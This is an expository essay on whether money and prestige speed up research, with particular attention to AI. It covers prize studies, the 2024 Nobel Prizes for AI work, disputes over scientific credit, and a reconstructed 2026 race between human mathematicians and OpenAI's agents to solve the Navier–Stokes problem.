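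Between 1856 and 1872 the society offered prizes for three groups of machines in turn on a fixed three-year cycle, so the timing did not depend on how active a field was. If it had favoured fields that were already improving fast, the prizes would have seemed to cause progress that was coming anyway. In those years, offering a gold medal raised the number of entries in its field by about 144 per cent and the number of patents by 12 to 16 per cent. Doubling the cash on offer raised patents by less than 1 per cent. The medals may have raised entries much more than patents because entering a show cost much less than developing a new machine.

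The society offered only sixteen gold medals in the years studied, so the estimates are based on few cases. The gold medal's effect on entries shrank when Brunt and colleagues also accounted for cash prizes. Over the full century, they found no clear effect of medals or cash on patents.

A medal was also good for business, because winners could advertise what the society called its "mark of approval". The average cash prize was worth about a third of the price of one machine, and makers complained that even the winners didn't recover their costs. Doubling the number of cash prizes brought in 23 per cent more entries, but raising their average value did not increase entries. Makers seem to have valued the cash prizes, like the medals, largely as proof to customers that the machine was good.

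Inventors who never entered the shows also patented more in the fields where the society offered medals. They had no chance of a medal, so honour can't explain their response. Brunt and colleagues suggest that inventors learned from the list of prizes where farmers wanted better machines.

It is also unclear how much of the activity was new. The 2011 version says that inventors switching from other fields can't explain the increase, but *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), the published version, says in its abstract that switching explains part of it. Total research effort therefore probably rose by less than the figures for the prize fields suggest.

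The Royal Society of Arts, another British society, also gave medals and cash but had less success. At first it refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the farm shows accepted patented machines, so exhibitors could have both the medal and the profits. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand of the Society's prizes between 1750 and 1850 and finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually took out patents and ignored the prizes.

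### An award with nothing attached

To separate the effect of honour from its value as career advertising, an experiment needs an award with no career value. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested such an award on the German-language Wikipedia. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she and a group of experienced editors gave 150 newcomers the "Edelweiss with Star", a small picture and a message on the editor's page. She chose the winners at random from newcomers who had made acceptable contributions. Most editors use pseudonyms, so winners could not easily use the award to impress an employer.

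In the month after the award, 42 per cent of the winners were active on the site, compared with 35 per cent of similar newcomers who had received nothing. For work on articles alone, the figures were 36 and 32 per cent. The gap in general activity narrowed but lasted for a year. In the fourth quarter, 26 per cent of winners and 23 per cent of the others were active, and by the fifth quarter the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

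This study is the best evidence here that recognition alone can change what people do, because it had 4,007 people and random selection. It is less clear that the winners wanted status, since only about 6 per cent displayed the award prominently. Winners were more likely than non-winners to join discussions with other editors (19 per cent against 13), which suggests that the award made some feel they belonged. Some wrote that they were pleased somebody had noticed their work.

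The award also came as a surprise, so nobody competed for it. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to being honoured, whereas a priority race depends on what people will do to win an honour. Making a few more edits to an encyclopaedia is a much smaller commitment than years of research.

### When money weakens honour

Money and honour may not be separate amounts that simply add together, although this section has so far treated them that way. Gallus cites an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) in which Israeli school pupils collected for charity. They raised the most when nobody paid them, less when they received 10 per cent of what they collected, and the least when they received 1 per cent. In a second experiment, students who received a tiny payment for each right answer on a test scored lower than unpaid students, while those who received a larger payment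 scored higher. A small payment can therefore weaken the wish to do something well, though a larger one can more than make up for that.

Part of the reason may be that people care what others think of them. Dan Ariely and colleagues (2009) found that payment made people work harder for a charity when nobody was watching but had little effect when their effort was public. An audience can't tell whether someone who is paid is working out of generosity. By the same reasoning, a very large salary might reduce the admiration a scientist gets for devotion to science, though probably not the admiration for a proof.

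Money can also add to honour. Exhibitors at the farm shows treated a cash prize as a certificate, and Gallus suggests that an award may make an employee's regular pay more meaningful.

Norwegian professors patented half as much after losing most of the money they could make from inventing. If the money had been crowding out their other reasons to invent, losing it should have strengthened those reasons, but any such effect was too weak to make up for the lost financial motive, at least for patents. Professors may have put more effort into their papers, which would not appear in the patent records.

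### Where the results disagree

Norway's 50 per cent drop looks much larger than anything in the American tax data, but the change in money was also much larger, because professors lost at least half of their rights. If an elasticity of 0.8 held for a change that large, losing half the income would reduce patents by about 43 per cent. American inventors and Norwegian professors may therefore have been about equally interested in money. The comparison is rough, because a tax applies to all of an inventor's income, while the reform applied only to income from inventions.

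The studies are harder to reconcile on the quality of inventions. In the model from Bell and colleagues, a tax deters the weakest potential inventors, so the average invention should get better. The twentieth-century patents show no such improvement. One explanation is that the patent records include only people who patented at least once. They omit anyone whom taxes discouraged from ever becoming an inventor, which is the group the model describes. Both studies could be right if taxes reduce the output of established inventors, good and ordinary alike, while mainly the less able avoid the career altogether.

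The percentages from the two studies of honour can't be compared directly because the tasks took such different amounts of effort. An editor needed a few minutes to return to Wikipedia, while a machine maker needed months to build something new. Neither study measured how much sooner anybody solved a problem.

### People who are rich and share a computer

Many leading AI researchers are already wealthy, unlike most of the people in these studies, and money usually matters less to people who have a lot of it. In one of the standard formulas that Bell and colleagues use, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what a person can spend. By that formula, somebody with $1 million would value another $10 million about 25 times as much as somebody with $100 million would. If the pleasure of recognition doesn't fade in the same way, honour should matter more relative to money as researchers get richer.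 But famous people may tire of praise too, and rich researchers have changed employers for very large offers.

Large teams weaken both money and honour as motives. In a company with thousands of employees, one person's extra work hardly affects the share price or that person's share of the credit. Gallus thinks that part of her award's effect came from showing editors that somebody had picked out their work from that of millions of others. A frontier developer could do the same with a prize that named individual researchers, even if the published paper named only the company. Both motives can stay strong for founders and chief executives, who often hold large stakes and receive much of the public credit.

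Wikipedia editing and AI research differ most in their need for computing. A Wikipedia editor who feels honoured can spend another evening writing, but an AI researcher can't start a bigger training run without the company's approval. Honour can speed up model training only if it also motivates the people who control the computers to approve larger runs.

For such a researcher, the effect of company taxes may be more informative than that of personal taxes. Company taxes fell on employers' profits and not directly on inventors' pay, yet the inventors produced fewer patents. Even a researcher who cares only about honour will get less done if lower profits lead her employer to buy fewer chips.

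## Judging the effect of the 2024 Nobel Prizes

In October 2024, two of the three Nobel Prizes in the natural sciences were awarded for work on AI. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the physics prize to John Hopfield of Princeton and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto. Half of the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, and the other half to David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington. If honours speed up AI research, the effect should be easier to see after a Nobel Prize than after almost any other award.

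The prize money was small by the standards of the AI industry. Each physics laureate received 5.5 million Swedish kronor. Hassabis and Jumper each received a quarter of the chemistry prize, or about $265,000 at the time. The following summer, Meta reportedly offered the AI researcher Matt Deitke more than 900 times as much as either of them received.

### Memories as valleys

Hopfield's contribution was a network that can restore a damaged pattern. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the physics committee describes his 1982 design as a set of nodes, each either on (1) or off (0), with a connection of some strength *w* between every pair. Each node in turn adds up the signals from the others, and switches on if the total is above zero and off if it isn't. The whole network has an energy, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

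$$E = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

Here *s* is the state of a node. Switching a node on changes the energy by minus the total signal it receives, so a node that follows the rule can lower the energy but never raise it. The energy therefore falls until it reaches a local minimum. Strengthening the connections between nodes that are both on in a picture stores the picture by creating a minimum there. A network that starts from a smudged copy will then usually settle into the original.

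Hinton, with Terrence Sejnowski and others, turned this into a network that learns what a kind of pattern tends to look like. In their Boltzmann machine, states with higher energy are less probable. Training adjusts the connections until the network produces patterns about as often as they occur in the examples, after which it can generate new ones. The machine was too slow at first to be of much use. In the 2000s Hinton used a simplified version to train networks with many layers, one layer at a time. Most researchers had thought it impractical to train such networks.

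Researchers later found other ways to train such networks, as the committee acknowledges, and today's language models don't use Boltzmann machines. The prize honoured work that later research built on, done between 18 and 42 years before the award.

### A contest with sealed answers

The chemistry prize was for work on two opposite problems. A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Baker began with a shape and looked for a chain that would fold into it. In 2003 his group made Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold nobody had seen in nature. Hassabis and Jumper began with the chain and predicted the shape, which could save structural biologists the months or years they spend on each protein crystal.

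Researchers had a good way to tell who was winning at prediction. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started a competition called CASP in 1994, and it has run every two years since. Experimenters who have just solved a structure keep it secret, the organisers send out only the chain, and teams submit their predictions by a deadline. The organisers then compare these with the real structures. A common score is

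$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where *P*₁ is the percentage of the chain's amino acids that lie within one ångström (roughly the width of an atom) of their true positions, *P*₂ the percentage within two, and so on. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. A score of 90 is about as good as an experiment, since experiments have errors too.

Up to 2016, the best teams averaged less than 40 on the hardest proteins, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024). DeepMind first entered in 2018 with its program AlphaFold and scored about 60. Two years later, AlphaFold2 scored about 90.

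Part of the first jump was already under way before AlphaFold. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins gives clues about which parts are close together. University researchers had greatly improved their use of these clues by 2016, and AlphaFold applied image-recognition networks to them. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in 2018, later wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that DeepMind's first result had been within the usual range of academic progress, though faster. He thought the 2020 result was very different.

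AlphaFold2 was a new design that used a transformer, as language models do, and produced atom positions directly instead of a map of distances that another program had to interpret. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024) says that the first version had reached a dead end, and that Jumper, who had joined after hearing rumours of a secret protein project, had the ideas that rescued the project. In Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, Moult said that on moderately hard proteins the best other teams typically scored 75, against about 90 for AlphaFold.

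CASP differs from the protein races that Hill and Stein studied because its deadline is fixed. A team gains a great deal from a more accurate prediction but nothing from finishing a month early, which removes most of the temptation to rush. CASP can therefore show that DeepMind was well ahead at the deadline, but not whether competition made it finish sooner.

### Baker's group catches up

DeepMind presented only an outline of AlphaFold2 at the meeting in December 2020. Minkyung Baek and others in Baker's group set out to build a similar program from what they had heard. They posted a preprint about their program, RoseTTAFold, in June 2021. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold2 but much better than what the group had before.

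DeepMind had submitted its own paper to *Nature* in May. It came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as the Baker group's paper in *Science*, and both teams released their code. The rival preprint may well have made DeepMind more eager to release its code. But DeepMind had finished the research by the previous November, so any such pressure affected the timing of the announcement.

The speed of the reply also makes it harder to say how far DeepMind moved the field forward. Other teams might have needed several more rounds of CASP to reach a score of 90 by themselves, but Baker's group needed about half a year once it learned from DeepMind's outline that the problem was solvable and roughly how. Knowing that the problem could be solved helped the group a great deal.

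The Academy honoured Baker for protein design, which he had been doing for two decades, and did not split the credit for structure prediction between the two teams. Its chemistry committee mentioned RoseTTAFold in a single sentence.

### What DeepMind hoped to get out of it

Hassabis seems to have wanted a Nobel Prize and planned for it. *Nobel prizes give Google the glow it craves* (2024), a Bloomberg opinion column in The Star, reports that he had told staff for years that he wanted DeepMind to win three to five Nobels over the next decade. He said at a press conference that he had hoped to win that year. In 2025, three people with knowledge of the effort told reporters that he had instructed staff to look for problems big enough that solving one could win a Nobel. A Google spokesperson replied that a Nobel had "never been an end in itself" and was the result of good research.

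Merton expected scientists to play down their wish for honours, so a leader who sets a target for winning them is unusual. The accounts of this target come from a columnist and unnamed colleagues, and a manager may talk about Nobel Prizes to motivate people who want them more than he does. But the accounts agree with each other, and some of the reported conversations took place before the 2024 prize.

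There was little sign of a large commercial return when DeepMind started. After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi wrote that the problem mattered far more to drug companies than to DeepMind's parent, Alphabet (quoted in Macdrifter's *AlphaFold CASP13 “What just happened?”*, 2018). He thought it embarrassing for Novartis, Merck and Pfizer that an outsider had beaten them. Alphabet did not found the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs until 2021. Isomorphic Labs' *Nobel Prize lecture* (2025) describes AlphaFold2 as the company's inspiration. DeepMind gave away the program and the predicted structures of about 200 million proteins. Years later, Alphabet's accounts still did not show AlphaFold as a significant source of revenue.

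Alphabet may have expected to gain in other ways. A famous result helps recruit scientists, and the Bloomberg column suggests that the prize could improve Google's standing with regulators who were accusing it of monopoly. DeepMind also became less open with its work as the commercial prospects improved. In January 2024, Isomorphic signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid $82.5 million up front. That May, DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code. It released the code in November but barred commercial use.

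DeepMind had more than 20 researchers and engineers on a financial trading project, about as many as the two dozen working on AlphaFold in 2020. Trading had the more obvious route to money, but former employees say that Hassabis's attention was elsewhere and the project faded away. They also say that the markets proved difficult even for AI, so the project might have failed even with his full support.

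AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that the wish for prestige can determine which problem a frontier developer works on. It's much weaker evidence about how that wish affects the pace of general AI development. Less than 2 per cent of DeepMind's roughly 1,500 staff worked on AlphaFold, and they were not building general AI models. If they would otherwise have done so, the hope of a Nobel slightly slowed the development of those models.

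### The quarrel over the physics prize

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, called the physics award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in the mailing-list thread *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025). He wrote that Hopfield and Hinton had republished methods from Ukraine and Japan without citing them, and had failed to correct this in later surveys.

The Ukrainian work was by Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with several layers in the 1960s. The Japanese work was by Shun-ichi Amari, who in 1972 described a network with feedback that could learn to store patterns, ten years before Hopfield's. Schmidhuber had already set out his version of the field's history in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). He made similar complaints in 2015 in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, which accused Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of citing one another heavily and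 ignoring the pioneers.

Schmidhuber has an interest in the matter because his own credit is also in question, though that doesn't make him wrong about the dates. He and Sepp Hochreiter invented a widely used network for processing sequences, which the physics committee mentions. The committee listed Amari's 1972 paper among earlier studies of networks with feedback, and wrote that Hinton and two colleagues had "reinvented" backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each connection in a network contributed to an error. Seppo Linnainmaa had described the underlying calculation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970. The committee did not mention Ivakhnenko in its history.

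Hinton had answered the charge about backpropagation in 2020, when Schmidhuber objected to another of Hinton's prizes. Hinton said he had never claimed to have invented the method, and that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors because they didn't know about them. He claimed credit for showing that backpropagation could make a network learn useful representations of its own. The Nobel committee took much the same view, and called this demonstration more important than the calculation.

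Schmidhuber is right that important parts of the work had been done before, but "plagiarism" means copying, and he has not shown that anyone copied. Merton would have expected independent reinvention. Schmidhuber's better point is that a scientist who learns of a predecessor should say so from then on, and the reply about backpropagation does not address Amari.

Stephen Grossberg of Boston University, another claimant, wrote to a neuroscience mailing list that the laureates had won for models they did not discover. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, he says he had been too busy building the field to fight for his priority. In an exchange that Grossberg (2024) reproduces, the physicist Sara Solla told him that he was comparing his dates with Hopfield's 1984 paper and ignoring the 1982 one. She added that the 1982 paper had nearly 28,000 citations,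 which shows how influential it was but not that it came first.

The disagreement lasts partly because the award was for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning", and people can reasonably disagree about which discoveries and inventions those are. Gross raised the same difficulty about discoveries in general. CASP left less to argue about because the teams had accepted the scoring before seeing the results.

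### Only three places

The Nobel Foundation's rules allow at most three people to share a prize. The 2024 chemistry prize had three winners, and two of the 34 authors on the AlphaFold2 paper were recognized for protein structure prediction. The other 32 were left in the position Merton called the 41st chair, after the French Academy, which has 40 seats and never admitted Descartes or Proust.

The physics prize had only two winners, so the three-person limit did not force the Academy to leave Amari out. He was alive and eligible, unlike Ivakhnenko, who died in 2007 (the Academy doesn't choose people who have already died). But several others also had a claim to the remaining place. Sejnowski had helped to create the Boltzmann machine, Kunihiko Fukushima had designed an ancestor of today's image-recognition networks, and LeCun and Bengio had developed those networks. Choosing any of these people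 would have given the others a new reason to complain.

A Nobel Prize has so few places that arguing for a forgotten scientist tends to mean arguing against a winner. A paper can cite both Amari and Hopfield, but supporters of a fourth candidate for a Nobel have to argue that one of the other three deserves it less, and it helps their case to say that person's work was unoriginal. This may be why people who had complained for years about missing citations began to talk about plagiarism and lost titles.

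The limit of three laureates per prize also gives scientists more to lose in a priority race. In the races to determine protein structures that Hill and Stein studied, the losers still received nearly half the citations, while a scientist who just misses a Nobel gets no share of it. But few members of a large team can hope to be among the three laureates, so the prize mostly motivates the team's leaders.

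### What happens after a prize

Prizes seem to attract people to a subject. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) examined hundreds of prizes and more than 11,000 research topics in 19 disciplines. They matched prizewinning topics with others that had been growing in the same way before the award. Over the five to ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics produced 40 per cent more papers than the matched ones, received 33 per cent more citations, and gained 37 per cent more newcomers and 47 per cent more star scientists.

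The growth was greater when the prize was for recent work, when it was specific to one discipline and when it came with money. Differences in research funding did not explain the growth. But committee members may pick topics they can see are about to grow, using knowledge that a count of past papers doesn't capture. In that case some of the growth would have happened without the prize. Growth in one topic can also mean less work on others, because newcomers may have left those topics to join it.

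The best-known study of prize winners themselves, however, found that their output fell after the award. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared winners of the Fields Medal, which is awarded every four years to mathematicians no older than 40, with similarly successful mathematicians who had won other major prizes but not the medal. The two groups published at about the same rate until the year of the award, after which the medallists published less. About a quarter of the medallists' later papers were on subjects new to them, compared with about a tenth for the others, and this accounted for roughly half of the drop.

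The medal's effect on mathematics may be better than the count of papers suggests, because a mathematician who takes the time to learn a new subject may find something more valuable than another paper on the old one. Borjas and Doran also measured only what happened after people won. Young mathematicians may have worked harder for years because they hoped for a medal. The comparison can't detect that, since the winners and the mathematicians they were compared with had all hoped for one.

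A prize might also make people admire the winner's existing work more, an example of the Matthew effect. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) measured this effect in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* by studying biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed as investigators, a prestigious post with generous funding. They counted citations only to papers published before the appointment, since the new money could not have improved those. Citations to these papers rose by about 12 per cent relative to matched papers by other scientists, but only for a short time. The increase was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had been less well known.

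That is a small effect for such a major honour, and it would be smaller still for somebody as famous as Hinton. Using the same appointments, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018) found in *Status Spillovers* that other people's papers on closely related topics received fewer citations after the announcement. This seems to conflict with the growth that Jin, Ma and Uzzi found. The two results are compatible if a prize draws more researchers into a subject while concentrating their attention on the winner, but nobody has tested that on the same set of prizes.

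### Looking for an effect on AI

To show that the 2024 prizes sped up AI research, we would want to compare similar fields, as the study of topics did. Work on protein structure prediction would need to have grown faster after October 2024 than work on a similar use of AI that won no prize, such as weather forecasting, when the two had been growing at similar rates before. We would also want evidence that developers moved people and computing towards the kind of science that wins prizes, ideally with internal records that cite the prize as a reason. No such study or records are public. The study of topics also measured growth over five to ten years, and only two years have passed since the 2024 prizes.

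Some of the expected changes followed the prizes. Google announced an AI "co-scientist" in February 2025, Anthropic began a programme to support scientific users that May, and OpenAI set up a science team in the autumn. But DeepMind had worked on scientific problems for years, and Microsoft had started a group for AI in science in 2022. OpenAI had also released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, a month before the prizes. Once models could do useful scientific work, companies had a reason to sell them to scientists regardless of the prizes.

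DeepMind's treatment of its own prize-winning project is more surprising. Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic, a day after Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI (Constantin 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Before that, according to Silicon Canals, DeepMind had moved him to work on coding tools. It then dissolved the AlphaFold team. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* points out that the program had largely achieved its goal and that outside scientists were continuing the work.

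DeepMind assigned the Nobel laureate John Jumper to work on coding tools, which customers were paying for. That would be an odd choice if the prize had persuaded the company to pursue more Nobels. Anthropic presumably gained some prestige by hiring Jumper, but it had not described his role when WinBuzzer's *Nobel Laureate John Jumper Leaves Google DeepMind For Anthropic* (2026) appeared, so his move does not show that Anthropic was expanding its scientific work.

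Hassabis moved away from products. In August 2026 he gave up running DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chair (Cyprus Mail, *Google AI shake up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role*, 2026). He got little satisfaction from being a technology executive, according to people familiar with his thinking cited in Albergotti's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (2026). One Google executive told Albergotti that people at the company felt the change would speed up its AI development. Google was then about six months behind its rivals in coding.

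This looks a little like the medallists' turn to new subjects after winning. But Hassabis preferred science long before 2024, and he might have stepped back without a prize. If the executive is right, the company's most prominent seeker of scientific honours had been slowing the race for better commercial models, at least in his last year.

Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. On the day of the award, he told the New York Times that the prize might make people take his warnings more seriously. A prize gives weight to its winner's views, whatever they are, and Hinton wanted AI companies to be more careful. If governments listen to him, the physics prize could slow AI development.

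The prizes could change what researchers who have not won think is possible. Before 2024, somebody at an AI company had little reason to expect a Nobel. TIME described that year's awards as the first to recognise AI's contributions to science, and wrote that Hassabis hoped they would not be the last. So far they have been the last. The 2025 science prizes went to work on quantum circuits, porous materials and the immune system. Laboratory News' *Nobel Prizes 2026 science winners named* (2026) reports that the six science laureates won for controlling nerve cells with light, detecting neutrinos from space and discovering chemical reactions that favour one of two mirror-image molecules.

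Shoba (2026) notes in *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* that the 2026 winners had waited between two and four decades. The prize for AlphaFold2 came in less than four years. For a researcher who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, a prize four years away is worth 82 per cent of one today, and a prize thirty years away is worth 23 per cent. The hope of a Nobel therefore gives AI researchers a much stronger reason to hurry if they expect to win as quickly as Hassabis and Jumper did than if they expect to wait as long as Hopfield did.

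## Reconstructing a priority race from its dates: the Navier–Stokes problem

A priority race leaves a better record than a Nobel Prize, whose effects are hard to isolate because they are spread over many people and many years. A race can be over in a week, and the people in it usually argue about the dates afterwards. To learn what drove them, we can list the dated events, note who vouches for each, and ask what each team did differently once it heard of a rival.

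In September 2026, two teams published proofs about fluid flow within about twelve hours of each other. One team was the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and the other was OpenAI. The two teams' accounts of the preceding weeks agree on most of the dates.

### The problem and its versions

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

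$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. With no viscosity (*ν* = 0), the Navier–Stokes equations become the Euler equations. Mathematicians thought a blowup more likely there, because friction tends to smooth the flow. In the unforced version of either problem, *f* is zero, so any blowup must happen without an outside force.

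The official description accepts any of four results, as Popular AI explains in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026). Options A and B are proofs that an unforced flow always stays smooth. Options C and D are proofs that a flow can blow up, and both permit a smooth force. OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The rules had allowed the force from the start, but some may still feel that OpenAI won through a loophole. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* attributes this possible reaction to the fact that most experts leave the force out when they write the equations.

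### Where the method came from

Neither team invented its basic approach. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing solutions to fluid equations that blow up under a force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their method as an infinite stack of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution that needs only a smooth force, but the forces add up to a rough one. For example, in a 2025 paper, Córdoba and two co-authors constructed a blowup for the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, which cover fluids of varying density, using a force with roughly 1.15 derivatives. The Clay problem requires a force with infinitely many derivatives, and both teams' achievement was to make the force that smooth.

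Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) credited Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. OpenAI's paper cites their work, but the company's announcement on X named none of the three (eChai Ventures' collection of posts, *The Navier-Stokes Week*, 2026). Merton had noticed that bystanders often argue for discoverers who keep quiet. Martínez-Zoroa said only that it would have been nice to do it themselves and that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

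### The dates

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge have a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that somebody has solved two Millennium problems, and sets the model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
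| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's system finds the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the start | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check and tells Buckmaster about the proof | Both |
| 7 September, 11:58 p.m. in New York | Buckmaster and Alpöge post three results, with a statement by Buckmaster | Public record |
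| 8 September, about 12 hours later | OpenAI posts its proof | Public record |

The August dates depend on Buckmaster's own account, but OpenAI accepts that the pair were first with the forced Euler result. The 1 September entry is probably the most valuable. A company accused of chasing other people's work had little to gain by admitting that a rumour prompted its own, so the admission is easier to believe than a denial would have been.

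OpenAI's timings can also be checked against Buckmaster's. The proof took 88 hours and the Lean check another 17, or 105 in total. Buckmaster says that OpenAI asked him for a call at 12:45 p.m. on Sunday 6 September. If the check was complete by then, OpenAI must have launched its first agents by about 12:45 a.m. on Wednesday, San Francisco time. Since it had the proof on Saturday, it can't have launched them before about 8 a.m. on Tuesday. The launch would therefore have come on Tuesday, the day of the rumour, or less than an hour after midnight.

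OpenAI's announcement leaves out a midweek exchange. On 3 September, Buckmaster wrote to the OpenAI mathematician that he and Alpöge had work they would post shortly. By his account, the mathematician replied that details would be useful "to avoid competing", and offered computing power. OpenAI's agents had been running for about two days by then, though the mathematician may not have known that. Buckmaster put off a meeting until the following week.

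### What the rumour changed

The rumour led OpenAI to redirect computing power towards famous open problems, but it did not prompt the training of the new model, which had begun four days before OpenAI heard the rumour.

OpenAI ran many copies of the model as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, and others tried to find a blowup. OpenAI also set easier problems, including the unforced Euler equations, for which nearly 100 agents proved blowup in about 50 hours. It then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model as its training went on. The group that found the Navier–Stokes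 proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

Since the Euler proof took about 50 of the 88 hours, the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes lasted at most 38 hours and can't have begun before Thursday 3 September. OpenAI says it chose Navier–Stokes because of the Euler proof, and that is reason enough. But by the weekend it also believed that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the same problem. We can't tell from the dates how much that belief influenced the choice.

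Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the effort's 300 billion output tokens, the units of text a model writes, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million. Both sums are large for mathematics but small for the AI industry, where Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million.

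The rumour therefore increased research on a few mathematical problems for less than a week. Neither account suggests that OpenAI trained its model any sooner because of it. The agents may even have taken up chips that could have been used for training.

It is harder to say how much sooner the world got the proof because of the rumour, but it seems likely to have been months at most. OpenAI would probably have tried such a capable model on famous problems before long. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who has worked on the problem, wrote after reading the pair's papers that nothing in principle seemed to stop their method from reaching Navier–Stokes. Alex Gerko, who runs a trading firm and funds a prize for AI in mathematics, guessed that the same result was a few months away on an ordinary budget.

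### A rumour that was wrong

eChai Ventures reproduces posts by Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI and spent that weekend trying to trace the rumour. An OpenAI employee's report had reached him third-hand that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. A friend at OpenAI then told him it was two. None of the people at OpenAI who were spreading the story could trace it to anybody outside the company. Glazer later heard that in its original form the rumour was that Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved both Navier–Stokes and another Millennium problem, the Hodge conjecture, "true".

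Almost every part of this rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved neither problem, and they described their work as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. "True" for Navier–Stokes would mean that flows always stay smooth, whereas the pair were showing that a related equation blows up. Anyone who took the rumour literally would have looked for the wrong kind of proof. So if OpenAI heard only this version, it learned nothing about the pair's method from it.

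Other versions of the rumour may have included more information. Buckmaster says that Alpöge had received tips that somebody had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. The economist Kevin Bryan wrote on X that OpenAI had pursued a path partly because of rumours about a strategy that might work, though he also thought it unfair to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's data. In its account, OpenAI mentions no such hint about strategy and says that it gave its agents every version of the problem.

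Even a false rumour can help a competitor by making a problem look solvable. David Baker's group matched much of AlphaFold2's performance within about half a year of seeing an outline of it. OpenAI had only a false rumour that somebody had succeeded, but that was enough for it to commit thousands of agents.

### Where the accounts differ

Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher spoke to Buckmaster twice on 6 September. Alpöge was not on the calls. Bubeck gave his version in posts on 8 September. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* compares those posts with Buckmaster's statement.

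| Point | Buckmaster | Bubeck and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human help | Bubeck claimed very little human input, but it emerged during the calls that a whole team had worked on the problem | The team had no research-level knowledge of fluid dynamics and could not contribute to the mathematics |
| Authorship | Bubeck said twice that he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work, but felt an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's |
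| "Why would you ruin your career?" | This was a threat | Bubeck meant to ask why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations. He withdrew the remark at once and has apologised |
| Independence | The collaboration was personal | The pair had used internal Anthropic models, so Bubeck felt he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy |
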